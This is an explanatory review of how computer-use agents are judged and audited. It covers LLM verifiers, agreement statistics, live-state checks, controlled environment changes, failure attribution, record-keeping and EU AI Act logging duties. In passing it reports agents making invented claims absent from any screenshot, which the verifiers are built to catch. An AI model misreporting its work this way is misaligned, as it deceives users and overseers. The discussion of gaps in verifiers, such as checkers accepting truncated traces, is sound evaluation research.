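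The distinction between an omission and a supported inference depends on whether the missing thing is "commonly known to exist". The judge uses its own background knowledge to decide this, and that knowledge may date from after the run. If the shop introduced gift wrapping in June, a newer judge model might wrongly fail the March run for not finding it.

### Two earlier judges

In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, judge runs from the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots. They could not use an answer key for most tasks, because only 22.3% had a "golden" answer that they expected to stay stable even in the short term. The rest were open-ended, had too many right answers to list, or asked for changing information such as flight prices. GPT-4V agreed with people on 85.3% of runs.

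This judge does not receive the agent's actions, and on a long run it may not receive the early screenshots either. According to *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026), the standard procedure supplies the final 15 screenshots. If the agent set the capacity filter near the start of a 40-screenshot run, the judge may have no evidence that it did so.

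The same paper had to use GPT-4o as the judge because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4V. Even someone who had kept every trace from 2024 could therefore no longer repeat the original judgement. If a new model gives a different verdict, the original verdict may have been wrong, or the two models may apply different standards.

WebJudge, from Xue and colleagues, first has a model list the key requirements of the task. The model then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps the ones that score above a threshold. Finally, it judges the run from the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions.

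WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because some agents do not give one and answers often contain false claims that mislead a judge. WebJudge agreed with people on 83.6% of Online-Mind2Web runs, compared with 73.9% for WebVoyager's judge, when both used GPT-4o. WebVoyager's judge also agreed with people less often on longer runs, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high on runs of up to 80 actions.

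Success on the kettle task, though, depends on the price the agent reports. An agent that opens the right page but reports £42.99 instead of £24.99 could pass WebJudge, unless the answer also appears in the list of actions.

### How the Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier reads the actions, the screenshots and the answer. For the kettle run, it would proceed as follows:

1. A model writes a list of criteria, each worth some points, from the task alone. It does not see the trace, so it cannot fit the criteria to what the agent did.
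2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion. A product page would score highly for the delivery date and a results page for the price comparison.
3. The software keeps the most relevant few screenshots for each criterion, preferring later ones in a tie.
4. A model notes what each of these screenshots shows.
5. The software drops criteria that turned out not to apply, such as "if no kettle can arrive by Friday, say so".
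6. A model checks the assumptions behind the remaining criteria against the screenshots.
7. It scores the criteria, trusting the screenshots over the agent's own statements. An earlier scoring used only the actions and text, and a difference between the two can expose an invented claim.
8. It looks for side effects, such as a kettle left in the basket when the user asked only for a price.
9. It decides whether the run succeeded.
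10. It names each error and the step where it happened.

A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls. The software can repeat steps 7 to 9, then take the median score and the majority verdict.

**Process and outcome.** The verifier gives two results. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned ÷ points available,

counting only the criteria that applied. In one run, the task was to find the cost of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for the search, 7 of 7 for checking that direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for the seat price. Its score was 10/13, or 0.77, just below the usual pass mark of 0.8. If there had been no direct flights, the last criterion would have dropped out, leaving 9/9.

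The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rounding $5.95 to $6 is acceptable, while buying a warranty nobody asked for is not.

The two results can differ when something outside the agent's control stops it. The agent loses no process points for:

- CAPTCHAs, and login pages for which it has no password
- a product or business that no longer exists
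- sold-out items and fully booked dates
- searches with no result that meets every requirement.

It does lose points for choosing the wrong product, making unsupported claims, ignoring a useful filter or giving up after one failed attempt.

If the shop blocked the March run with a CAPTCHA and the agent reported it, the process score can still be 1 even though the run failed. A judge can confirm the CAPTCHA from the screenshot long after the shop has stopped showing it. The process score isn't protected in this way when the cause of the failure never appeared on the screen, as with a stale stock figure.

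### Cohen's kappa

Comparisons of judges often use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two judges each pass 30 of 100 runs and give the same verdict on 80:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A passes** | 20 | 10 |
| **Judge A fails** | 10 | 60 |

If the judges passed 30 runs each at random, they would both pass 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of runs and both fail 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. They would agree on 58% by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining 42% that they actually achieved:

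κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Judge B could mark every run as failed without looking and still agree with Judge A on 70 of them, but kappa would be 0.

Kappa also depends on how many runs the judges pass. If each passed 50 runs instead of 30 and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60.

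### Testing the verifiers against people

Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, a set of traces with human verdicts, to compare the three verifiers. All the traces come from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. The team's experts labelled 140 traces from WebTailBench, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled 106 from Online-Mind2Web.

| Outcome verdicts | WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | WebJudge (o4-mini) | Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) |
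|---|---|---|---|
| **140 traces:** failed runs it passed | 45% | 22% | 1% |
| Successful runs it rejected | 24% | 33% | 32% |
| Kappa with annotators | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| **106 traces:** failed runs it passed | 60% | 40% | 8% |
| Successful runs it rejected | 12% | 12% | 31% |
| Kappa with annotators | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The rates for the 106 traces correspond to about 17 successes and 89 failures. WebVoyager's judge passed about 15 of the successes and 53 of the failures, which would give a success rate of 64%, compared with the annotators' 16%.

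The Universal Verifier used a newer model, which explains part of its lead. Running WebVoyager's judge on GPT-5.2 cut its false positive rate on the 140 traces from 45% to 10%, but it also rejected more of the successful runs, 44% instead of 24%. Its kappa rose to 0.43, still well below the Universal Verifier's 0.64, so most of the lead seems to come from the method.

The results on the 140 traces probably make the verifier look better than it is, because its designers used those traces to refine its instructions. The 106 traces are a fairer test, though the way the annotators labelled them raises a different problem.

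### Does the verifier match human agreement?

Rosset and colleagues claim that their verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Their evidence comes from annotators' judgments of the 106 traces. The annotators first saw the verifier's criteria, but not its scores, and gave their own verdicts. They then read the verifier's verdict and reasoning, and could revise theirs.

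They changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure, and 33 moved towards the verifier's verdict.

The paper reports rates, but it is possible to work out the counts behind them:

| | Annotators: success | Annotators: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Before seeing the verdict:** verifier passed | 11 | 4 |
| Verifier failed | 18 | 73 |
| **After seeing the verdict:** verifier passed | 11 | 4 |
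| Verifier failed | 6 | 85 |

The number of successes the annotators labeled fell from 29 to 17, and kappa between the annotators and the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The headline kappa of 0.58 is an average over three runs of the verifier and uses the labels the annotators gave after seeing a verdict.

Kappa between annotators was 0.57 before they saw the verifier's verdict and 0.53 afterwards. The paper compares the verifier's kappa of 0.58 with this range. When only the judgements made before seeing the verdict are counted, the verifier's kappa with the annotators is 0.39, lower than the 0.57 between annotators.

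With so few traces, the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.23 on the first figure and 0.16 on the second, so chance could explain the gap between them. These data don't establish the claim, though it may be true.

(Kappa between annotators fell even though their raw agreement rose from 79.6% to 82.5%. They passed fewer runs in the second stage, so they would have agreed more often by chance.)

The reasons the annotators changed their minds matter more than how often they did. Some had clearly missed something. In one run, the agent was looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters and sorted by price, and an annotator passed the run, but the verifier flagged a cheaper listing still visible in the results. In another run, the agent listed services at UPS parcel shops that sounded normal but appeared in no screenshot.

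In both cases the evidence was in the trace, and a second look improved the verdict. But people may accept a wrong explanation because it is long and confident. The team could test this by showing annotators deliberately false verdicts and counting how often they accept them.

The verifier's low false positive rate is better supported, because it hardly depends on the choice of labels. In both stages, the annotators rejected 4 of the runs it passed. But it passed only 15 runs, so about a quarter of its passes were wrong by the annotators' standard. When most runs fail, a judge can have a low false positive rate even if its passes are unreliable.

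### Judging old traces again

A judge that reads only traces can revise old scores without visiting a single website. Rosset and colleagues did this for two agents on several benchmarks:

| Success rate (%) | Original judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B on WebVoyager | 74.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5 on WebVoyager | 90.6 | 71.0 |
| Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web | 62.0 | 48.6 |

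Both judges scored the same runs, so changes to the websites cannot explain the differences. GPT-5 stays ahead, but Fara-7B's score on WebVoyager falls by half.

The lower scores are not necessarily accurate, since the Universal Verifier rejects many real successes. If its error rates on WebVoyager matched those in the comparison of the three verifiers, Fara-7B's 37.9% would correspond to a true success rate of about 49%. Using the error rates from the annotators' independent judgements instead gives almost 100%, which is implausible. The error rates evidently differ between benchmarks, so the true score is unknown.

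The verifier's own judgement also varies when repeated. With identical instructions, its kappa on the 140 traces ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, because the model wrote different criteria each time. Saving the criteria removes that source of variation, but the choice of scoring model still matters. With the same saved criteria, GPT-4o passed 34% of the failed runs and rejected 14% of the successful ones, while GPT-5.2 passed none of the failed runs and rejected 28% of the successful ones.

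In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 traces from five benchmarks. When the screenshots were not enough to judge a run, the experts could go back to the environment, which is no longer possible once a website has changed. Two people labelled a subset of the traces and agreed on 89.3% of outcomes.

The team tested 12 model judges and measured their precision, the share of runs judged successful that really were. None exceeded 70%. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks reached 83.8% precision but recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. They often missed a success because the agent had found a valid solution that the rules did not cover. Xue and colleagues report that WebJudge later reached 82.0% precision on the same traces.

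An expert working with Rosset and colleagues then examined 30 traces that had been labelled as successes and rejected 8 of them. The agent had ended all 30 runs itself. In one rejected run, the task was to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a mattress advert with a phone screenshot.

The expert rejected 8 of the 30 labelled successes, or 27%. The paper calls this a false positive rate, but that term means the share of true failures that were labelled as successes. The sample is small, with a 95% Wilson interval from 14% to 44%, and a single person applied the project's own, rather strict, guidelines.

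If the 27% is roughly right, the precision figures overstate how precise lenient judges are. A judge that passes the mattress run is counted as correct, while one that rejects it is counted as missing a success.

### How much model judges disagree

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *CUAAudit*, gave five models only the instruction and the final screenshot, and compared their verdicts with those of each benchmark's official checks. The models were already old by the paper's publication in March 2026. The table shows three of the five, along with kappa for the two strongest:

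| | macOS | Windows | Linux (OSWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accuracy | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, accuracy | 82% | 66% | 68% |
| Kappa between GPT-4o and Claude | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Kappa ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 across all pairs of models. For most pairs, agreement was highest on the macOS tasks, but the operating system may not be the cause, because the three benchmarks also contain different tasks.

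Sumyk and Kosovan attribute much of the disagreement between judges to facts that one screenshot cannot show, such as hidden settings or a change that appeared only briefly. Each judge then makes its own assumptions about what is missing. They suggest treating disagreement as a sign that a run needs more evidence, which is an easy way to pick out old verdicts worth checking. This will miss runs where every judge makes the same wrong assumption.

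The models also output confidence estimates. Sumyk and Kosovan report that GPT-4o's were well calibrated, with a Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result) of 0.091 on Windows. This is hard to reconcile with its 71% accuracy. If the verdict was always the outcome the model rated more likely, each wrong verdict adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared differences, so a 29% error rate gives a score of at least 0.073. To reach 0.091, the model's confidence must have been close to 50% whenever it was wrong and close to 100% whenever it was right. Few models' confidence tracks their errors that closely, so these figures need an independent check.

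### What the live machine adds

A judge that sees only screenshots, however accurate, cannot tell that a file was left unsaved or that an order never reached the database. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a verifier that can inspect either a recording or the machine as the agent left it.

The verifier breaks the task into requirements and marks each one as met, unmet or unknown. It distinguishes "attested" evidence, such as a file's contents or a screenshot taken after an action, from "asserted" evidence, such as the agent's claim to have finished. The verifier can use an assertion to decide where to look, but cannot mark a requirement as met on an assertion alone.

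The clearest test of live state used 74 runs on an Android emulator, 33 of them successful. One version of the verifier could inspect only the live phone's screen, while the other could also read the phone's files and databases.

| | Screen only | Screen, files and databases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.0% | 90.5% |
| Runs it could decide | 45% | 82% |
| Successes it recognised | 19 of 33 | 29 of 33 |
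| Failures it passed | 3 of 41 | 3 of 41 |

Reading the stored data raised accuracy by 13.5 points, and every extra correct decision relied on a file or an app's database. The gain came entirely from recognising more successes. In a separate example, an agent asked to record one video recorded three. Two other verifiers passed the run, but the phone's media files showed the extra recordings.

Both versions in this test had access to the live phone, so the 13.5 points measure the value of stored data over the screen. Sun and colleagues also tested the verifier on recordings, where its accuracy on Android tasks was higher, at 94.3%. This does not mean that recordings are better evidence, because an undecided run counts as a failure only on the live phone. On a recording, the verifier instead makes a quick judgement from the last five screenshots and the action log. It needed this fallback for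 23% of the WebArena recordings.

Recordings can hold more evidence if testers plan for it. When Sun and colleagues added accessibility trees to WebArena screenshots, the share of runs that the verifier could decide from evidence rose from 33% to 75%. Accuracy stayed at 80.0%, so the verifier's quick judgements had been right about as often as the evidence-based verdicts that replaced them. But a verdict that cites a line of recorded text is easier for a reader to check than a quick judgement.

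Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of the verifier's 28 apparent false positives on live OSWorld runs to official checkers wrongly failing the agent.

In the Android tests, the software saves a snapshot of the phone when each run ends. A tester can restore it in about 15 seconds, even months later, to repeat the inspection or try a better verifier on the same end state. This would also work for a kettle purchase on a self-hosted shop, but not on a public one, where the tester has no copy of the order database.

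## How can an audit tell an agent's failure from a change in its environment?

A verdict that a run failed leaves open what caused the failure. Suppose a user tells the agent to buy the cheapest suitable kettle as long as it costs less than £25. The agent reads a price of £24.99 and places an order, and a verifier fails the run because the order came to £27.99. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What would have happened | Evidence that would show it |
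|---|---|---|
| The agent erred | The checkout page showed £27.99, and the agent ordered anyway | The page in the model's input, followed by the order |
| The environment changed | The shop raised the price after the agent read it, and no later page showed the new price | The shop's price history, and every page it sent |
| The change never reached the agent | The checkout page showed £27.99, but the software took its screenshot before the total loaded | The page the shop sent, compared with the model's input |
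| The grader was wrong | The kettle cost £24.99, and the verifier counted £3 for delivery as part of the price | The order record and the verifier's code |

An ordinary trace can support the first explanation if a screenshot shows the higher price. It can't distinguish the second from the third, because in both cases the agent saw only £24.99. To tell those two apart, an auditor needs both the shop's records and the agent's, and a reliable way to put their events in order. If the two computers' clocks differ by a few seconds, a price change just before the order may appear to come just after it.

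More than one explanation can be true. The shop may have raised the price, and the agent may also have overlooked the new price shown at the checkout.

### What a second run can tell an auditor

Rerunning the task is an obvious first step, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose an environmental fault spoils 10 of every 100 runs, and the agent fails 40% of the other 90 through its own mistakes. The environment then causes 10 of the 46 failures, so there is a 22% chance that it caused any given failure.

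If the fault was brief, such as a price that changed between two clicks, a second run happens under different conditions. Its success or failure is not evidence of what the shop did during the first run, so the chance stays at 22%.

If the fault lasts, for example because the shop has blocked the tester's network address, a successful rerun rules it out and a failed one makes it more likely. All 10 runs spoiled by the block would fail again, along with 40% of the 36 failures that were the agent's own, or about 14.4. After a second failure, the chance that the environment was responsible rises to 10/24.4, or 41%. A faulty grader has the same effect as a lasting block because it rejects a correct run every time.

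A rerun in the same account can also overwrite evidence, such as the basket and the order history, so an auditor should save whatever is still there before trying again.

### Changing a record on purpose

The *EnvOS* team, at the company QpiAI in Bangalore, avoids guessing about the environment by making the change itself, at a known moment. In its clinic task, an agent uses email, a calendar and a booking site to arrange a suitable appointment:

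1. The agent opens a page that lists the clinic's sessions and their locations. The software records that the server sent the page and that its contents reached the model.
2. When the agent next makes a request in the booking form, the server changes the location stored for the session. It does this once and doesn't announce it.
3. Before confirming, the agent sees one of three things: nothing extra, a reminder with a link to the session's record, or the same reminder and link with the current location.
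4. The agent confirms a booking, and a program compares it with the database at that moment.

The first two steps must happen in that order. If the location changed before the agent saw the old one, the agent would never have outdated information, and the run would test something else.

*EnvOS* describes each such change with four parts, ρ = (δ, τ, c, g), where δ is the change to the stored record, τ is the event that triggers it, c is how the agent may learn of it, and g is a guard that stops the change from happening twice. Keeping δ and c separate lets the team vary what the agent sees while keeping the database change the same.

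Before any run, scripts that use no model try out each test. One script follows a correct route to show that the task is still possible after the change. Others deliberately make a particular mistake, such as keeping the old location, and the grader must fail them. The team also gives the grader damaged records that it should reject and unusual but valid ones that it should accept. A test can't be used if any check fails or cannot finish.

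These checks and later audits uncovered 11 defects in the team's own software. Seven were in code already used to judge real model runs, so the fourth explanation in the first table deserves serious consideration.

### Served, delivered and understood

*EnvOS* separates three events that a trace usually doesn't distinguish: the server sends a page (served), the page's contents enter the model's input (delivered), and the model takes in a value from the page and uses it (understood). Logs can establish the first two, but no log records the third, and even a correct booking doesn't prove that it happened.

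It can be hard to decide what counts as delivery, and the choice can change an agent's measured success rate. In an earlier set of clinic runs, Claude Sonnet 5 received each page as text and an image file that it had to open itself. In three failed runs, the updated information was in the text, but Sonnet never opened the image. The team's original rule would have excluded those three runs as undelivered, but the team had not enforced it. After seeing the results, the team changed the rule to accept either text or image. Sonnet's reported success rate was therefore 6 out of 10, instead of the 6 out of 7 that the original rule would have given.

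The new rule is defensible because the agent could choose whether to open the image. Excusing a run because the agent chose not to open it would hide a real weakness. But an auditor who chooses the rule after seeing the outcomes can move the score in either direction, so the rule needs to be set beforehand.

The software now checks whether a run is valid before it checks whether the agent succeeded. If the model's provider rejected the request, or the promised information never arrived, the run doesn't count and the team may replace it, with at most six replacements per experiment. If the agent uses up its allowed actions, the run counts as a failure and the team may not replace it.

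An older version checked for success first, so it never reviewed runs that had passed. At least one version of the delivery rule would have excluded 9 of the 53 successes counted that way. This order of checking tends to inflate an agent's score, as does Browser Use's review of only failed runs.

### Did the agents notice the change?

The second task is to approve an insurance claim. After the agent has read the policy, the server changes the limit on what the insurer will pay. The correct amount is

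approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit).

For example, if the limit on a £900 claim with a £100 deductible rises from £600 to £1,000, the correct payout rises from £600 to £800. An agent that copies the new limit gets it wrong, so the task is a little more demanding than noticing a new number.

| Successful runs | Nothing extra shown | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
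| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 |

In the clinic task, the comparison between the last two columns is strong for such a small experiment. Opus attempted the same 16 bookings with each display. 13 bookings succeeded only when Opus saw the current location, none succeeded only with the reminder, and 3 had the same result both ways. If the two displays were equally useful, each of the 13 would have been equally likely to favor either one. The chance of all 13 favoring the same display would then be 2 × 0.5¹³, or about 0.00024.

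The paper contains twelve such tests, and the more tests a team runs, the more likely it is that one will look convincing by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. After the correction, the clinic result has a p-value of 0.0029, far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Sonnet's insurance result is less secure. Eight claims improved and none got worse, which gives a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.0078. This passes the test that the team registered in advance, but the correction raises it to 0.078. The team settled on its list of twelve tests only after the insurance results were available, so neither figure is clearly the right one. Gemini's result could not have reached the threshold, because only five claims differed and the p-value would be 0.0625 even if all five had changed in the same direction.

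For Opus's 0 out of 16, the records establish only that the location changed after Opus had seen the old one, and that Opus booked with the outdated information while the session's record was still available. Nobody had told Opus about the change or instructed it to look again. Whether Opus was at fault depends on how much checking a user could reasonably expect, which can't be determined from a log.

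The instructions may also explain why Opus did so well on the insurance task. They refer to the policy in force at the time of approval, which hints that the agent should check it. Without any extra display, Opus reopened the policy after the change in all ten runs, while Sonnet did so in one. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the hint is only a likely reason.

The experiments also don't measure how much harm the change itself did, because the record changed in all the runs in the table and there were too few runs without a relevant change for a fair comparison. In the clinic task, showing the location also saved the agent a visit to another page, which matters when it has only 48 actions. Opus followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with a reminder.

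The study was also limited in scale. Each model attempted each case once per condition, in a made-up workplace of 14 services, through a browser interface that supplied text as well as screenshots. The team tried to prepare a screenshot-only version but stopped before testing any model because pages didn't fit on the screen in 18 of 144 checks.

### When the records themselves are wrong

An audit can go wrong if its evidence is damaged or incomplete. The *EnvOS* team tested this by altering saved records and running its checks on them. GPT-6 designed one set of alterations from the written rules, without seeing the team's code, and the team carried them out. An agent based on Gemini designed another set and wrote the program to make them, and the team ran that program without reading it.

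| | Designed by GPT-6 | Designed and built by a Gemini agent |
|---|---|---|
| Altered records | 26 | 39 |
| Caught | 24 | 25 |
| No verdict | 2 | 2 |
| Accepted as clean | 0 | 12 |
| Valid records wrongly rejected | 0 of 10 | 3 of 16 |
| Altered records caught by simple log checks | 4 | 4 |

The second column is the better guide to how the checks handle an unexpected problem, though their true performance may lie between the two columns. The team disputes 19 of the Gemini agent's 56 expected verdicts, and some do look mistaken, since three of the supposedly new records were identical to the originals. Without the disputed cases, the checks caught 25 of 29 altered records and accepted 2, but the team raised its objections after seeing the scores.

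The simple log checks were also narrower in scope. They were short programs that checked the order of events and the final result, and many of the alterations affected fields they never read. A separate comparison used only alterations within that scope. Both methods caught 11 of 12 in the clinic task, but in the insurance task the full method caught 10 of 12 and the simple checks caught 6.

In one alteration, the team cut off the end of an insurance trace, including the approval, and left the other files unchanged. All the checkers accepted the trace as a complete and successful run because they examined the listed steps but did not check whether any were missing.

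Sometimes the evidence an audit needs was never saved. In earlier clinic runs, a correct booking had to use the nearest later free appointment, but nobody had recorded which appointments were free. When the team re-examined 78 runs with separate code, it could fully confirm all 32 failures but none of the 46 successes. Missing records make successes harder to confirm because every requirement has to be checked, whereas one broken requirement is enough to establish a failure.

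The same team wrote the environment, the grader and the code that re-checked the grader, and all three rely on the same saved files. An outside group working from its own records would provide much better evidence that the method works.

### Finding the decisive step from a trace

Most auditors have nothing like this control and must start from a trace of a run that has already failed. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches such a trace for the "critical failure", the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover. If the agent opens the wrong kettle's page but notices and goes back, that failure isn't the critical one.

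The software works in four stages:

1. It converts the trace to a common format.
2. A model writes rules that the run should obey, based on the descriptions of the agent's tools, any written policy, and what has happened so far.
3. The software tests each step against the rules that apply to it and lists the violations with their evidence.
4. A model judge reads the trace and the list, then names the critical step and one of nine causes.

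In one retail run, an agent fetched a product's details and reported that 11 T-shirts were available. The software generated a rule that the reported number must match the data, recounted the items, and found a mismatch.

To test the method, Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed traces by hand, which took 62.5 hours. Three people who independently labelled 30 of the traces agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.89. The table compares the GPT-5 judge on its own with the same judge given the violations and a checklist of causes.

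| Source of the traces | Traces | Median steps | Right step, judge alone (%) | Right step, AgentRx (%) | Right cause, judge alone (%) | Right cause, AgentRx (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail service | 39 | 36 | 29.9 | 39.3 | 30.8 | 47.0 |
| Flash, faults in cloud services | 42 | 3 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 59.5 |
| Magentic-One, web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 42.4 |
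| Nine other kinds of task | 45 | 10 | 51.9 | 61.5 | 46.7 | 59.3 |

Averaged over all the traces, the extra evidence raised the share of steps identified correctly from about 49% to 54%. The paper's main figures are slightly higher because they use whichever version of the method did best on each source. The 80% on Flash is largely due to its short traces, since a guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. On the web tasks, which are closest to computer use, the software missed the critical step in nearly two-thirds of runs.

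The method checks the agent's statements against what the tools returned, so it assumes that the tools' answers are true and the trace is complete. In the clinic task, an agent that read the old location and booked with it would have broken no rule that the software could derive from the trace. The method also assumes that the run failed. If the grader marked a successful run as a failure, the judge may still name a critical step, although it can answer that the evidence is inconclusive.

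Two of the nine causes can lie in the environment. "System failure" means a service was unreachable, and "guardrails triggered" covers safety policies and blocked access. Together they account for about 18 of the 170 traces. None of the nine causes covers a value that changed after the agent read it.

A judge can overlook even a visible fault in the environment. In one Flash run, a database query failed because the service had a problem, but most of the violations concerned how the agent had written its query and which machines it had chosen, so they pointed the judge towards the agent. Violations can also help, and on the retail traces they raised accuracy for system failures from zero to 67%, but this was a single trace judged three times.

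A trace shows only that the agent didn't recover after the suspected step, but the method also assumes that it couldn't have. Testing this assumption requires restoring a snapshot taken just after that step and letting the agent continue several times. The method is therefore most useful for choosing which step to investigate first.

### Which records are worth keeping?

| Record | Question it answers | Storage | Privacy |
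|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | What did the agent do, and in what order? | Very small | May include typed passwords and addresses |
| Screenshots | What was on the screen? | Often several megabytes per run | Anything visible, including other people's messages |
| Exact model input | What reached the agent? | Small as text, larger with images | The user's instructions and everything the agent read |
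| Page structure | Which element did a click hit, and what was covered or off the screen? | Moderate | Hidden fields and account details |
| Network responses | What did the site send, even if no screenshot caught it? | Tens of megabytes for a short run | Cookies and login tokens that could give access to the account |
| Server events | When did a price or booking change, and who changed it? | Small for one run | Other customers' activity |
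| Snapshots | What would happen from this state, and what did the run leave behind? | Often gigabytes | Almost everything on the machine |
| Version hashes | Are these the same files and software as before? | A few dozen bytes each | Almost none |

The first three are practical to keep for every run. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a research tool that covers the third thoroughly. TRACE records the full context before each model call, the request sent to the provider, and every change to the agent's memory and files. It also saves both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, since the two may differ.

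Server events are the best evidence of whether the environment changed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of checking a test mail server's log when an agent says it has sent an email. Only the owner of a public online shop has such a log, so the closest substitute there is the network responses, which show what the shop sent and when.

**Hashes** identify files without preserving them. One old list of software versions from *EnvOS* survives only as a hash, so the team could recognise the list but can't read it. Hashes can also detect later changes. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) reports that an audit recalculated the hashes of 12 trace files and found that all 12 matched. But someone who edits a file can also replace the hash stored beside it, as was done deliberately in the altered records above. *NovaFabric* (2026), on a recorder for agent runs,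 argues that a log anyone can edit is poor evidence, and proposes sealing records cryptographically. A seal proves that a record hasn't changed since it was sealed, but not that it was complete or true to begin with.

Strict version checks can also delay an experiment. *EnvOS* reports that while Sonnet was being tested on the clinic task, somebody edited a program used to write the paper. The edit changed a hash, and the software blocked further runs for about nine hours. The file was restored, but the experiment reached only 21 of its 51 planned runs before the deadline, so it produced no result.

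*StructAgent* (2026), which describes a system for long desktop tasks, acknowledges that the system's runs on OSWorld will not repeat exactly. The system saves the settings, screenshots, actions, results and verification logs so that others can at least inspect what happened.

A team that can't store full records of every run might keep them for all the failures and a random sample of the successes. Without any successes, nobody could find the runs that passed by mistake, though keeping only the failures would save more space. For public sites, the evidence behind the final answer matters most. Han suggests storing a dated screenshot with the answer, which takes up very little space.

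### What published reporting lists ask for

Several recent papers propose lists of what an evaluation should disclose. They overlap a good deal on the agent and less on its environment.

- *AI Agent Systems* (2026) asks for complete traces, including what the agent sent to each tool and what came back, along with the versions of the environment and results from several random seeds.
- *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a log of each evaluation as the testers actually ran it, the differences between runs, and a way for others to get the saved files.
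- *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) asks how the environment was reset, what network access and login details the agent had, and whether the run affected other people or live services. It also wants testers to report separately what the agent attempted, what it completed and what somebody verified from outside.
- *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes a "Minimal Reproducible Evaluation Package", with exact versions of the environment and tasks and logs detailed enough to replay a failure and find its cause.

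The last of these requires the most, but a log of observations and actions on a public site can't meet that standard if the agent never received the deciding fact. Any of these lists would be more useful if it also stated which outside services a run relied on and whether the testers had those services' records.

The separation of outcomes in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* helps most in finding a cause. In the example at the start of this section, a single "fail" would hide that the agent attempted and completed an order, and that the dispute is about whether the order met the user's conditions.

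### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties on logs and investigations, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include some systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The Act could well cover an agent that screens job applicants, but it normally wouldn't cover one that shops for household goods.

As adopted in 2024, the Act has three articles that bear on audits:

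- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep those logs, as far as it controls them, for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
- **Article 73** requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

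The law firm Jones Walker puts the deadline for reports at 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident.

The logging duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 and 19. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law.

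Article 73 is in a different part of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026 according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the provisions that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so it is unclear how much effect the reporting duty can have before December 2027.

Once they apply, these duties will mainly help auditors establish what the agent did. Article 19 covers logs under the provider's control, and the provider of a shopping or recruitment agent doesn't control the websites the agent visits. The six-month retention period could also end before anyone disputes a verdict. For example, the provider could lawfully have deleted the logs of a March run by October.
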